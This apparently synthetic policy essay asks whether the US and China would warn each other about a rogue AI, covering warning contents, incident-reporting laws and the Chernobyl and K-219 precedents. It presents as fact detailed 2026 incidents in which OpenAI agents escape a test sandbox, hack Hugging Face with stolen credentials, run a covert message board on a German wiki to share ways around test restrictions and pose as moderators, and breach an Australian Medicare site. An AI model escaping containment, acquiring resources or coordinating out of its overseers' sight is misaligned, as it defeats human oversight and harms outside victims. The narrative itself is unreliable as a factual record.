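# Would the United States and China Warn Each Other About a Rogue AI?

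## What would a warning about a rogue AI say, and who would send it?

A rogue AI is an AI system that its developer and operator cannot immediately stop and that is pursuing goals they did not authorise. Researchers more often use the term "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes catastrophes in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". Most of the information that governments could usefully share concerns the first kind, in which somebody can still shut the system down.

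Once a rogue AI has left the machines its developer controls, it needs computing power from somewhere else. To get that, it needs money, accounts, login credentials or access to other people's systems. Gaining any of these is called resource acquisition. Parts of this have already happened. In July 2026, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked outside organisations, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

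The United States and China lead the world in building advanced AI, and companies in both countries rent out computing power. A rogue AI could easily be using machines in both countries at once while only one government, the detecting state, knows about it. A warning is a message from the detecting state telling the other government that a rogue AI is active, sent early enough for that government to act.

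Other kinds of message resemble a warning. A developer may report an incident to its own government. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system in which AI providers agree beforehand what counts as an incident, promptly notify an agency when one occurs, and afterwards strengthen their defences. Nobody abroad hears of such a report unless the government passes it on. Officials of two countries may also routinely exchange incident data, such as a write-up of a failure that engineers repaired months ago. The recipient learns from it but has nothing urgent to do. A diplomatic protest assigns blame and demands redress, so the sender must first decide who is at fault.

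A warning can go out before anyone knows who is at fault. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh propose a channel that would carry factual, technical information and leave out attribution and intelligence sharing. They define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A rogue AI that has so far only rented some servers might not meet that definition, even though a warning would be most useful at that stage. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

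### The rented servers

Suppose a US agency is tracing stolen cloud credentials and finds that an AI system is using them to rent servers. No person seems to be directing it. The servers are split evenly between American and Chinese data centres. Both countries are therefore exposed states, meaning that the rogue AI is using or harming their computers, firms or citizens.

The agency can ask American companies to cut off their half of the servers. It has no such power over the Chinese half, so it must tell Beijing, break into the Chinese servers itself, or let them run. Breaking in would be an attack, and Chinese defenders would see it as one.

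Much then depends on the originating state, the country whose developer made the model.

If the model is American, Washington would be admitting to its main rival that an American company had lost control of its product, and Chinese officials would learn something about what the product can do. But no other sender could help as much, because the developer holds the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and so can recognise copies and describe how the system behaved in testing. Staying silent is also risky, since Chinese technicians may find the servers anyway and discover an American model running on Chinese machines under stolen names. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that one side could easily mistake an unintended AI-enabled cyber action by the other for deliberate hostility, and that governments may have little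 time or information to tell a failure from an attack. An early warning would be some evidence that the intrusion was not an American operation, but imperfect evidence, because a government running such an operation might send the same message once it expected discovery.

If the model is Chinese, Beijing will learn from the same message that a Chinese company has failed and that an American agency noticed first. Chinese officials may take it as an accusation, and will certainly wonder how the agency knew. The United States still has a selfish reason to send it. The Chinese developer probably knows the system better than anyone, and American defenders would want that knowledge for their own half of the servers, so the warning is partly a request for help. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many models for anyone to download. According to experts cited in The Straits Times' *How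 China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), people can modify and redistribute such models with little oversight. Identifying the model as Chinese would therefore not show who started this copy, and a prudent sender would name the model without blaming its developer.

If nobody knows whose model it is, the warning is least embarrassing to send but gives the recipient the least information. The agency will be tempted to wait until its analysts have an answer. Waiting seems to be a mistake in the case of the rented servers, since a Chinese company can cut off a machine without knowing whose model is on it. The difficulty is that each government may privately suspect the system belongs to the other, and Beijing may doubt Washington's claim not to know.

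If a Chinese agency made the discovery instead, and half of the servers were in American data centres, the choices would be the same, but the officials making them would probably start from different assumptions. A Center for American Progress report suggests that the Communist Party leadership sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under competitive pressure, and believes it has China's own developers under control. If so, a Chinese agency would be inclined to presume the model was American, and its warning might well sound like a protest. Beijing would still have a strong motive to get the servers shut down, whoever made the model, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule, according to the same report.

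### What the message would contain

For the rented servers, a useful warning would contain most of the following.

| Contents of the warning | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|
| Payment and cloud accounts the system is using | Freeze the money and suspend the rentals |
| Stolen credentials and access keys | Revoke the keys and alert their rightful owners |
| Network addresses and locations of servers | Cut the servers off, keeping a copy of what is on them |
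| Behaviour: how the system spreads, and how it reacts to losing a server | Search for copies that nobody has found yet, and plan the order of the shutdown |
| Software flaws it is exploiting | Patch them, or take the vulnerable machines offline |
| Identity of the model, if known | Consult the developer and estimate what the system can do |
| Confidence: what the sender has confirmed and what it is guessing | Decide how drastic a step the evidence justifies |

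A sender could leave some of this out and still help a great deal. Chinese companies could act on the accounts, keys and addresses alone, which need not reveal whose model it is. The statement of confidence is the easiest item to omit, but omitting it is perhaps the most unwise choice. If a government shuts down a data centre based on a guess and finds an ordinary customer there, it will be slower to act on the next message.

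The agency that found the servers would probably not write to Beijing itself. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could lead on the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with AI developers. Their Chinese counterparts would be the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Pairing diplomats with AI bodies is sensible because diplomats have the standing to address a foreign government but cannot assess a list of compromised servers. Xiao uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for the wider problem that companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge, while governments hold the power to manage a national crisis. Both countries would face this problem with the rented servers, because American engineers would have to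 inform American officials, and Chinese officials would then have to inform the people who run the data centres.

Every step takes time, and the list goes stale quickly. An account is easy to freeze when its holder does not expect it, but after the first freeze a capable system can move its remaining money, rent under other names and copy itself to machines that are not on any list. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a developer's safety staff fear that an AI system will soon hack its way out, copy itself to a remote data centre and escape further attempts at control. The paper recommends that the United States make sure it can quickly tell other countries about AI emergencies. Somani and colleagues likewise warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

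It would be better for Washington to warn Beijing first, so that both countries can cut off their halves of the AI's servers together. If American companies cut off theirs on Monday and Washington warns Beijing on Tuesday, the copies in China have a day's notice. But warning first means leaving a rogue AI running on American machines until Beijing answers, which is a lot to ask of the officials responsible for those machines. Existing lines are also slow. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Karson and Koh. If, for illustration, the AI doubled its servers every 12 hours, it would grow from 100 servers to 1,600 in that time.

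### How seriously each government takes loss of control

Officials who think a rogue AI is a fantasy will not send a warning about one or act on a warning they receive. But at least once, in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, both governments joined 27 other nations in acknowledging risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*).

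Chinese regulators have since described something very close to resource acquisition. According to The Straits Times, they wrote in a September 2024 safety framework that they could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources by itself, replicating and seeking power. A year later, the Cyberspace Administration added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. Its May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, list "operational loss of control" among the security risks and require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

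President Xi Jinping's statements need more careful reading. Karson and Koh cite his phrase "technological loss of control" (技术失控) as one sign that the two governments' perceptions of AI risk are converging. The phrase comes from a speech to the Politburo on 30 January 2026, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Planning ahead for and developing future industries") (Xi 2026). Xi was discussing fields such as quantum technology, fusion and brain–computer interfaces, and he mentioned loss of control once, alongside ethical lapses and the abuse of data. The first official summary, available in translation from CSIS (*习近平在中共中央政治局第二十四次集体学习时强调*, 2026), has only a general call to "guard against related risks".

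The stronger evidence is a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, in which Xi (2026) called for early warning and emergency response systems, said that AI must stay "always under human control", and asked for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the China specialist Rebecca Arcesati identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Arcesati is not sure that it shows concern about AI systems with aims of their own, since "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Scholars at Tsinghua University found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI when they compiled the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part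 II)* (2025). An American message that spoke only of "loss of control" might therefore puzzle its readers in Beijing, but they would understand a list of server addresses.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 mentions AI security once, in a long list of things for officials to monitor that also includes the weather, animal diseases and unusual financial movements (full text in Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). Its list of emergency types includes network security and data security but not AI. The plan is therefore weaker evidence than some descriptions suggest. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes it as placing AI security incidents next to earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Karson and Koh make the same comparison. A rogue AI in Chinese data centres would presumably count as a network-security emergency, which the Cyberspace Administration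 coordinates. The plan also instructs officials to escalate decisively in improbable, high-risk, extreme events, which could include a rogue AI. Its reporting rules require officials to inform higher authorities, and none mentions a foreign government.

Others in China play down the danger. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has also dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A Chinese official who shares that view might see an American warning as another such attempt.

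American executive action in 2026 has approached the matter mainly through cybersecurity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the executive order of 2 June, puts the defence of government networks and critical infrastructure first. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order bases its category of "covered frontier models" on advanced cyber capabilities and sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software flaws and distribute patches. The clearinghouse could use a Chinese warning about the flaws a rogue AI was exploiting. The order also tells the Attorney General to give priority to cases against people who use AI, or employ AI agents, for illegal access, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump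 Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), but there may be no such person behind the rented servers. A separate presidential memorandum that month covers the government's own systems, directing national security agencies to ensure that the AI they field is "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

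In public the administration has sounded less worried. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, arguing that China would not. That month The Straits Times wrote in a headline that Trump "brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China". But the administration has acted more cautiously than this suggests. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system for the most advanced models, and export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market for weeks.

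A government can refuse to slow down and still want to be warned. Later in September, Bessent said that American and Chinese officials had discussed a proposal to alert each other to dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that US officials announced plans for an incident channel, a line for messages between the two governments about AI incidents, before Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, but that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

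## Who noticed the rogue AI agents of 2026, and who was told?

A government can warn its rival only about what it knows, and governments were not the first to know about the rogue AI agents of 2026. A company under attack discovered one of the three best-documented incidents, the administrator of a little-used website discovered another, and a developer discovered the third while reviewing its own records.

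All three incidents involved agents that ran, or appear to have run, on OpenAI's models. They are borderline cases of rogue AI. The agents were working on tasks OpenAI had set them, and they broke into or misused other people's systems to get the answers. OpenAI could stop them once its staff understood what was happening, which took between several days and several weeks.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets from developers around the world. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and a research prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and tried to seal the agents off from the internet. The agents got out through a flaw in supporting software, then guessed that Hugging Face might be storing the test's solutions.

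Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 traded messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. The figures come from METR, an AI research institute, whose report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises.

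OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists what the agents acquired. They found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines. They also used four accounts belonging to other people, each on a different outside service, including one as a relay and another as storage (OpenAI 2026). The scale was modest, and there is no sign that the agents acquired the resources for anything beyond the test.

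OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. According to its report, the message board dated back to mid-May, and around 26 May an internal team saw agents using it and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package software, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, and the next day OpenAI told JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw. When tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the message board meant, according to the report.

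The agents were on the internet again by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The company's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and its staff fixed the vulnerabilities and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents and said the company did not know which model the agents ran on. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

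OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI says it linked the break-in to its agents only on 20 July, after a new alarm on its network. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced while dealing with the break-in. OpenAI then told Hugging Face, halted the test and went public on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had stopped every model in the prototype's family, but it then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

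There is a dispute about when OpenAI knew. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* says two people told Reuters that the company recognised the agent as its own on 16 July, after Hugging Face's post. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. Even four days can matter, because legal reporting deadlines generally run from when a company knows.

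The US government first heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. The FBI knew of it before OpenAI realized that its agent was responsible, according to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which also relays Reuters' reporting. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) cites a White House official as saying that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department the following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI's public statement mentions the companies it was notifying but no government.

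There is no public sign that Washington told Beijing, or any other government, about the attack. Chinese officials could read the posts of 16 and 21 July, and they had some reason to care because Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face used one of those models, the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to investigate the attack. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked analysis of the attack records because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so this use sent no information about the attack to China.

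A private message to Beijing in those days would have had some value, because OpenAI's agents were at large on the company's internal network until 19 July and their methods might also have worked against a Chinese platform. But the FBI could have passed on only Hugging Face's description of an intruder of unknown origin.

### The German wiki

On 24 May 2026, AI agents began writing on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they had found a way to use that access to write. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki by Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors, collects about 18,000 of the agents' posts, most of them from DseWiki.

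These agents mainly gained a place to talk. They pooled answers to timed research questions, shared ways to get around the restrictions in their test environment, and posed as the site's moderators. They also set up regular signals to work out when their runs would end, and seem to have obtained disposable email addresses. The researchers think this swarm was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

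The German wiki's administrator noticed the agents' activity before the wider public did in late August, although Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, describes it as undetected until then. By 19 June the administrator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, and one agent responded by making a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. Visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI began on 21 June. The agents all but stopped the next day, though they made a few edits in early July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-linked addresses visited the wiki.

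The researchers conclude that OpenAI found the message board and intervened. Their evidence is circumstantial, because an agent can be wrong about who made it and the researchers could not see OpenAI's internal records. Still, the agents' statements, the visits and the abrupt stop are together hard to explain any other way. If the researchers are right, somebody at OpenAI knew about the board 75 days before they made it public on 4 September. They point out that neither OpenAI's report on Hugging Face nor METR's explicitly mentions the wiki.

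The silence may have done harm inside the company too. When the alarm came on 27 June, the on-call staff let the hacking test go on. The largest burst of OpenAI-linked visits to the wiki had come one day earlier. If the staff had known that another group of agents had just built a message board on a public website, they might have judged the alarm differently.

No government appears in this story. Most of the wiki's human users seem to have been German and its servers Austrian, so a notice would naturally have gone to the German or Austrian government. There is no public sign that OpenAI or the US government notified either one, or that anyone told the Chinese government. The wiki's administrator had the best early view, but would have seen what looked like a flood of spam. Most people heard about the incident from the press, including a Reuters report that TechSpot relays in *OpenAI agents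 turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026).

### The Medicare statistics service

In the Australian case, documents tabled in parliament on 23 November show almost hour by hour how the news spread. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got the server to follow its instructions, read public and non-public files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI described the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's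 Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agent may also have reached three other government systems.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing its agents' past runs and had written it up by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI first told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, in an email about a "security vulnerability". It sent the email to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, began investigating the flaw after the weekend, and confirmed it on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived, three months after the breach.

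The email's wording and the address it was sent to probably explain some of the nine-day delay. Services Australia had received a report of a flaw, so it checked whether the flaw was real, as agencies normally do. A message telling the cyber coordinator that an American company's AI had already broken in would have been harder to put off.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay unacceptable and complained to Altman in person. His public complaint was about the company. There is no public sign that the US government warned Australia, a close ally, or that it knew about the breach before Australia did. Albanese then described the hack in a speech at the United Nations, as Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. No government had told the rest of the world in the other two cases. Beijing could have learned of the hack from the speech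 if it had not heard already, but the agent's run was long over, so the speech came too late to serve as a warning. There is no sign of a separate, private message to China.

### Counting incidents from outside

Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar cases there have been. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried to count misbehaviour by AI systems in public use. Its *Scheming in the Wild* (2026) draws on exchanges with AI systems that users posted on the social network X. It defines an incident as a case in which a deployed system acted against its user's intentions, or acted covertly or deceptively. The researchers found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold.

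This is a much wider category than rogue AI, and some of the rise may come from more people using agents and posting about them. It also leaves out the most relevant cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, the wiki and the Medicare site were all apparently running inside OpenAI, where no customer could watch them and post a screenshot. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another such case, a pre-release model that OpenAI paused after it left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. To learn about agents like these, a government depends on the developer, a victim with good monitoring, or luck.

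### What companies must report

Several laws oblige companies to tell a government about serious incidents. They differ in who must report and how quickly.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What sets it off | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
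| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators of critical infrastructure, to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, once CISA's rule is in force |
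| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Network operators, to the cyberspace authorities, or to sector regulators and the police | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

The European duty most clearly requires a company to tell a foreign authority about an American model. Under the code, which OpenAI signed in 2025, the time limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. For Hugging Face, that would mean 25 July by OpenAI's account and 21 July by that of Reuters' sources. The Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the European market, so they might not cover an incident involving only an unreleased prototype. The Hugging Face attack is easier to classify than the Medicare case because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

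SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower than its reputation suggests. It treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and none of the three incidents did. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about the Hugging Face incident. The agents were in a test, but it was designed to measure hacking, not deception, and it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI or merely evaded it. The clause would be very hard to apply to the Medicare agent, which read some statistics and wrote one file.

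Federal law imposed no equivalent duty on AI developers when SB 53 took effect. The 2022 act on critical infrastructure requires reports only from victims, and only in designated sectors. If an AI agent broke into an American power company, the company would have to report it, but the agent's developer would not, even if only the developer understood what had happened. Staff at the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws might have received details of the flaw in JFrog's product without learning that hundreds of agents had exploited it.

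China's deadlines are far shorter. Measures that took effect in November 2025 give an ordinary company four hours to report an incident to its provincial cyberspace administration, which must pass the most serious cases to the national administration within an hour. Incidents are graded by the damage they cause, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. A rogue AI renting servers in a Chinese data centre under a false name might cause no such damage until late. The duty to report also falls on whoever operates the network, so it was not designed for a developer whose model has escaped to someone else's machines.

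Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI had documented it. Even a law with a four-hour deadline could have removed only the other 29, so the news would still not have reached Canberra before August. To learn of the breach sooner, OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of its own agents, which it says it has since put in place.

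### Where the chain breaks

For Washington to warn Beijing about an escaped American model, the developer must notice the escape, someone must tell a federal official, and that official must decide to pass the news on. In 2026 the trouble began inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the alarm of 27 June, but in the wiki incident OpenAI seems to have understood enough to intervene and then told nobody outside the company.

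Companies informed governments haphazardly. Hugging Face apparently contacted law enforcement on its own initiative, and OpenAI wrote to a public inbox in Canberra. A report under SB 53 would go to a California emergency office in Sacramento. The law allows the state to forward the report to the federal government but does not require it, and a message to China is unlikely to start in a state emergency office.

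None of these laws obliges a government that receives a report to tell another government. Washington and Beijing began to address that gap in September 2026 with their incident channel. A government may also have its own reasons to keep quiet about a weakness, and the 2026 incidents are poor evidence of how strong those reasons are. There is no sign that any US official knew about the wiki or the Medicare breach before the public or the Australians did. Hugging Face published its own account within days of the attack on it, so Washington had little time to tell Beijing anything that wasn't already public. The lack of a warning therefore seems to be due more to ignorance than to a decision to withhold one.

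All three incidents also began at an American company, so the only evidence about China is the text of its rules. A Chinese developer that lost control of an agent would probably have to tell Chinese authorities sooner than OpenAI told anyone, if the damage was large enough to require a report. No comparable Chinese case is public, so it is unknown whether the US government would then hear about it.

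Beijing might hear of an incident quickly, without Washington's help, from a Chinese company that OpenAI had notified. OpenAI has said that it notifies the owners of affected services directly. It has not named all of them, and nothing suggests that any is Chinese. But if an American AI agent took over accounts at a Chinese cloud company, and OpenAI wrote to that company as it wrote to Services Australia, the company could have to report to its provincial regulator within four hours. Beijing might then know before the White House did, and Chinese officials would wonder why the American government had not told them.

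## What would a government give away by warning its rival?

Suppose the American agency has traced the rented servers and is ready to warn Beijing. Some officials will object, mostly because of what Chinese analysts could learn from the warning besides the danger itself.

### What the message would reveal

A warning would most obviously reveal that somebody had lost control of a model. If the model were American, Beijing would learn that a developer's safeguards had failed, and roughly when. Chinese diplomats could bring this up in any argument about whose AI is safer, but Chinese engineers could do little with it. American companies have not always kept such failures secret, as OpenAI showed when it announced its own ten days after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The warning would give away more if the model came from a secret government programme that Beijing had not known about.

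Revealing security flaws is a more practical worry. A description precise enough for Chinese engineers to patch a flaw would also let Chinese hackers exploit it on any American machine that has not been patched. This risk is temporary if the software's maker has a fix ready, and Washington could send the server addresses at once and the flaw a few days later to allow time for patching. But if American spies have been using the same flaw, they would lose it for good when China patched its machines.

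An account of the AI's behaviour also shows how capable the model is. If the United States mentions that the system found two unknown software flaws without help, Chinese analysts learn that such a model exists, perhaps months before its developer planned to show it to anyone. The addresses may give away even more, because if the AI has copied itself, its model weights are on those machines, and Chinese agencies would know where to look for them.

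Intelligence officers would probably object most to exposing sources and methods, meaning how the agency learned what it knows. If every Chinese address on the list also appears in American cloud companies' records, the list reveals little. If some are visible only from inside a Chinese company's network, Beijing will conclude that the agency has access to that network and will shut the agency out. A longer list helps Chinese defenders more, but it also helps Beijing work out where the agency was looking.

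A warning also gives the recipient grounds for complaint. It would show when American officials knew of the danger, and a Chinese cloud company could cite it in a claim for compensation. Beijing might ban some American AI products or demand limits on American developers. South Africa faced similar restrictions after it promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, when other governments restricted travel from the region.

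A warning could also cause problems at home. In the United States, members of Congress may ask why Beijing heard before they did, and the developer could face lawsuits, lost customers and tighter licensing. In China, if the party leadership believes it has the country's developers under control, an official who proposes warning Washington about a Chinese model must first risk telling the leadership that it is wrong.

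Washington could limit the warning to addresses and indicators (technical traces, such as file fingerprints or patterns of network traffic, that let a defender recognise the system). That would avoid some of these disclosures, but not all.

| What a full warning gives away | What remains after stripping it down |
|---|---|
| Somebody lost control of a model | Beijing learns that a system is loose, but not whose it is |
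| Security flaws | Little, unless an indicator shows how the AI gets in |
| The model's capability | Little at first, but Chinese engineers can study the servers |
| Sources and methods | Nearly everything, because the addresses are the revealing part |
| Grounds for blame and claims | No admission of fault, but still proof of when Washington knew |
| Embarrassment at home | Little, for as long as the message stays secret |

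Removing details from the message therefore protects the developer much better than it protects the intelligence agency. The agency could leave out any address it could only have learned by spying, but the servers at those addresses would keep running. It could also ask an American cloud company to send the list to a Chinese one as an ordinary abuse report. That would hide the agency's role, but the report might sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

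No government is publicly known to have weighed these costs for a rogue AI, so the best available evidence comes from other accidents that crossed borders or threatened to.

### Chernobyl, April 1986

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986, and Moscow made no public statement for two days.

Part of the delay was due to ignorance. The first official report to the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, wrongly stated that the reactor core was cooling and that nobody needed to evacuate the nearby city, according to the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). The Soviet leader, Gorbachev, later recalled that the leadership had not realised until that evening that the reactor had exploded.

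Ignorance only partly explains the delay. When the Politburo met on 28 April, it heard that the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), a translation of the minutes, shows that nobody openly argued for silence. Gorbachev wanted a quick statement, and Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. But the only disclosure they agreed on was a press announcement. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested giving special information to friendly countries that bought Soviet reactor equipment, but nobody proposed warning the countries downwind.

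Sweden was already finding out for itself. That morning, employees who had walked across open ground set off radiation alarms when they reached the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes what followed. The institute heard at about 10 a.m., and for a while Forsmark itself was the suspected source. At 12:15 the news reached a defence research institute, which ran a network of highly sensitive air samplers to check whether countries were obeying nuclear test bans. The mix of radioactive elements in its latest Stockholm sample showed that a reactor had failed, and weather data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the defence institute had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

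Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that there had been no accident, according to a second-hand account on the website Swedes in the States. They admitted the accident only when Sweden said it would file an alert with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy. The announcement on Soviet television that day, which RFE/RL reproduces, was four sentences long in translation and did not mention radiation.

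The silence made other governments doubt what Moscow said next. American intelligence analysts called the official figure of two deaths "preposterous", although the National Security Archive notes that two people died on the first day. On 30 April the White House called on Moscow to meet its international obligations to inform other countries, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA. In private, Jack Matlock of the US National Security Council described the Soviet handling as a "PR fiasco" that Washington could exploit indirectly, but he advised against pushing too hard.

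Moscow could have warned its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident without revealing much. A message on 27 April could have given the cloud's size and direction without mentioning the reactor's design, which Soviet leaders did not yet know was partly to blame. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) shows from Politburo records that they had learned by July that the design was at fault as well as the operators. This was probably the most damaging secret of all, because other reactors of the same type shared the flaw.

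### The submarine K-219, October 1986

Less than six months later, the same leaders reported an accident almost immediately. On 3 October, an explosion in a missile tube crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying about 30 nuclear warheads, near Bermuda. Moscow informed the United States the same day, according to the National Security Archive (2016). However, Reagan (1986), in *Diary Entry*, recorded the message on 4 October and added, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." According to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, Gorbachev's message arrived two hours before the Soviet news agency reported the fire, and it assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or accidental missile launch.

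Chernobyl had shown Gorbachev how much secrecy could hurt the Soviet Union's image. This time he was also due to meet Reagan in Iceland on 11 October, and both wanted the summit to go well. An unexplained emergency on a missile submarine in the western Atlantic could have looked like a threat. It would also have been difficult to hide, since the submarine was on the surface with smoke coming out of it, and the Americans watched the crew leave.

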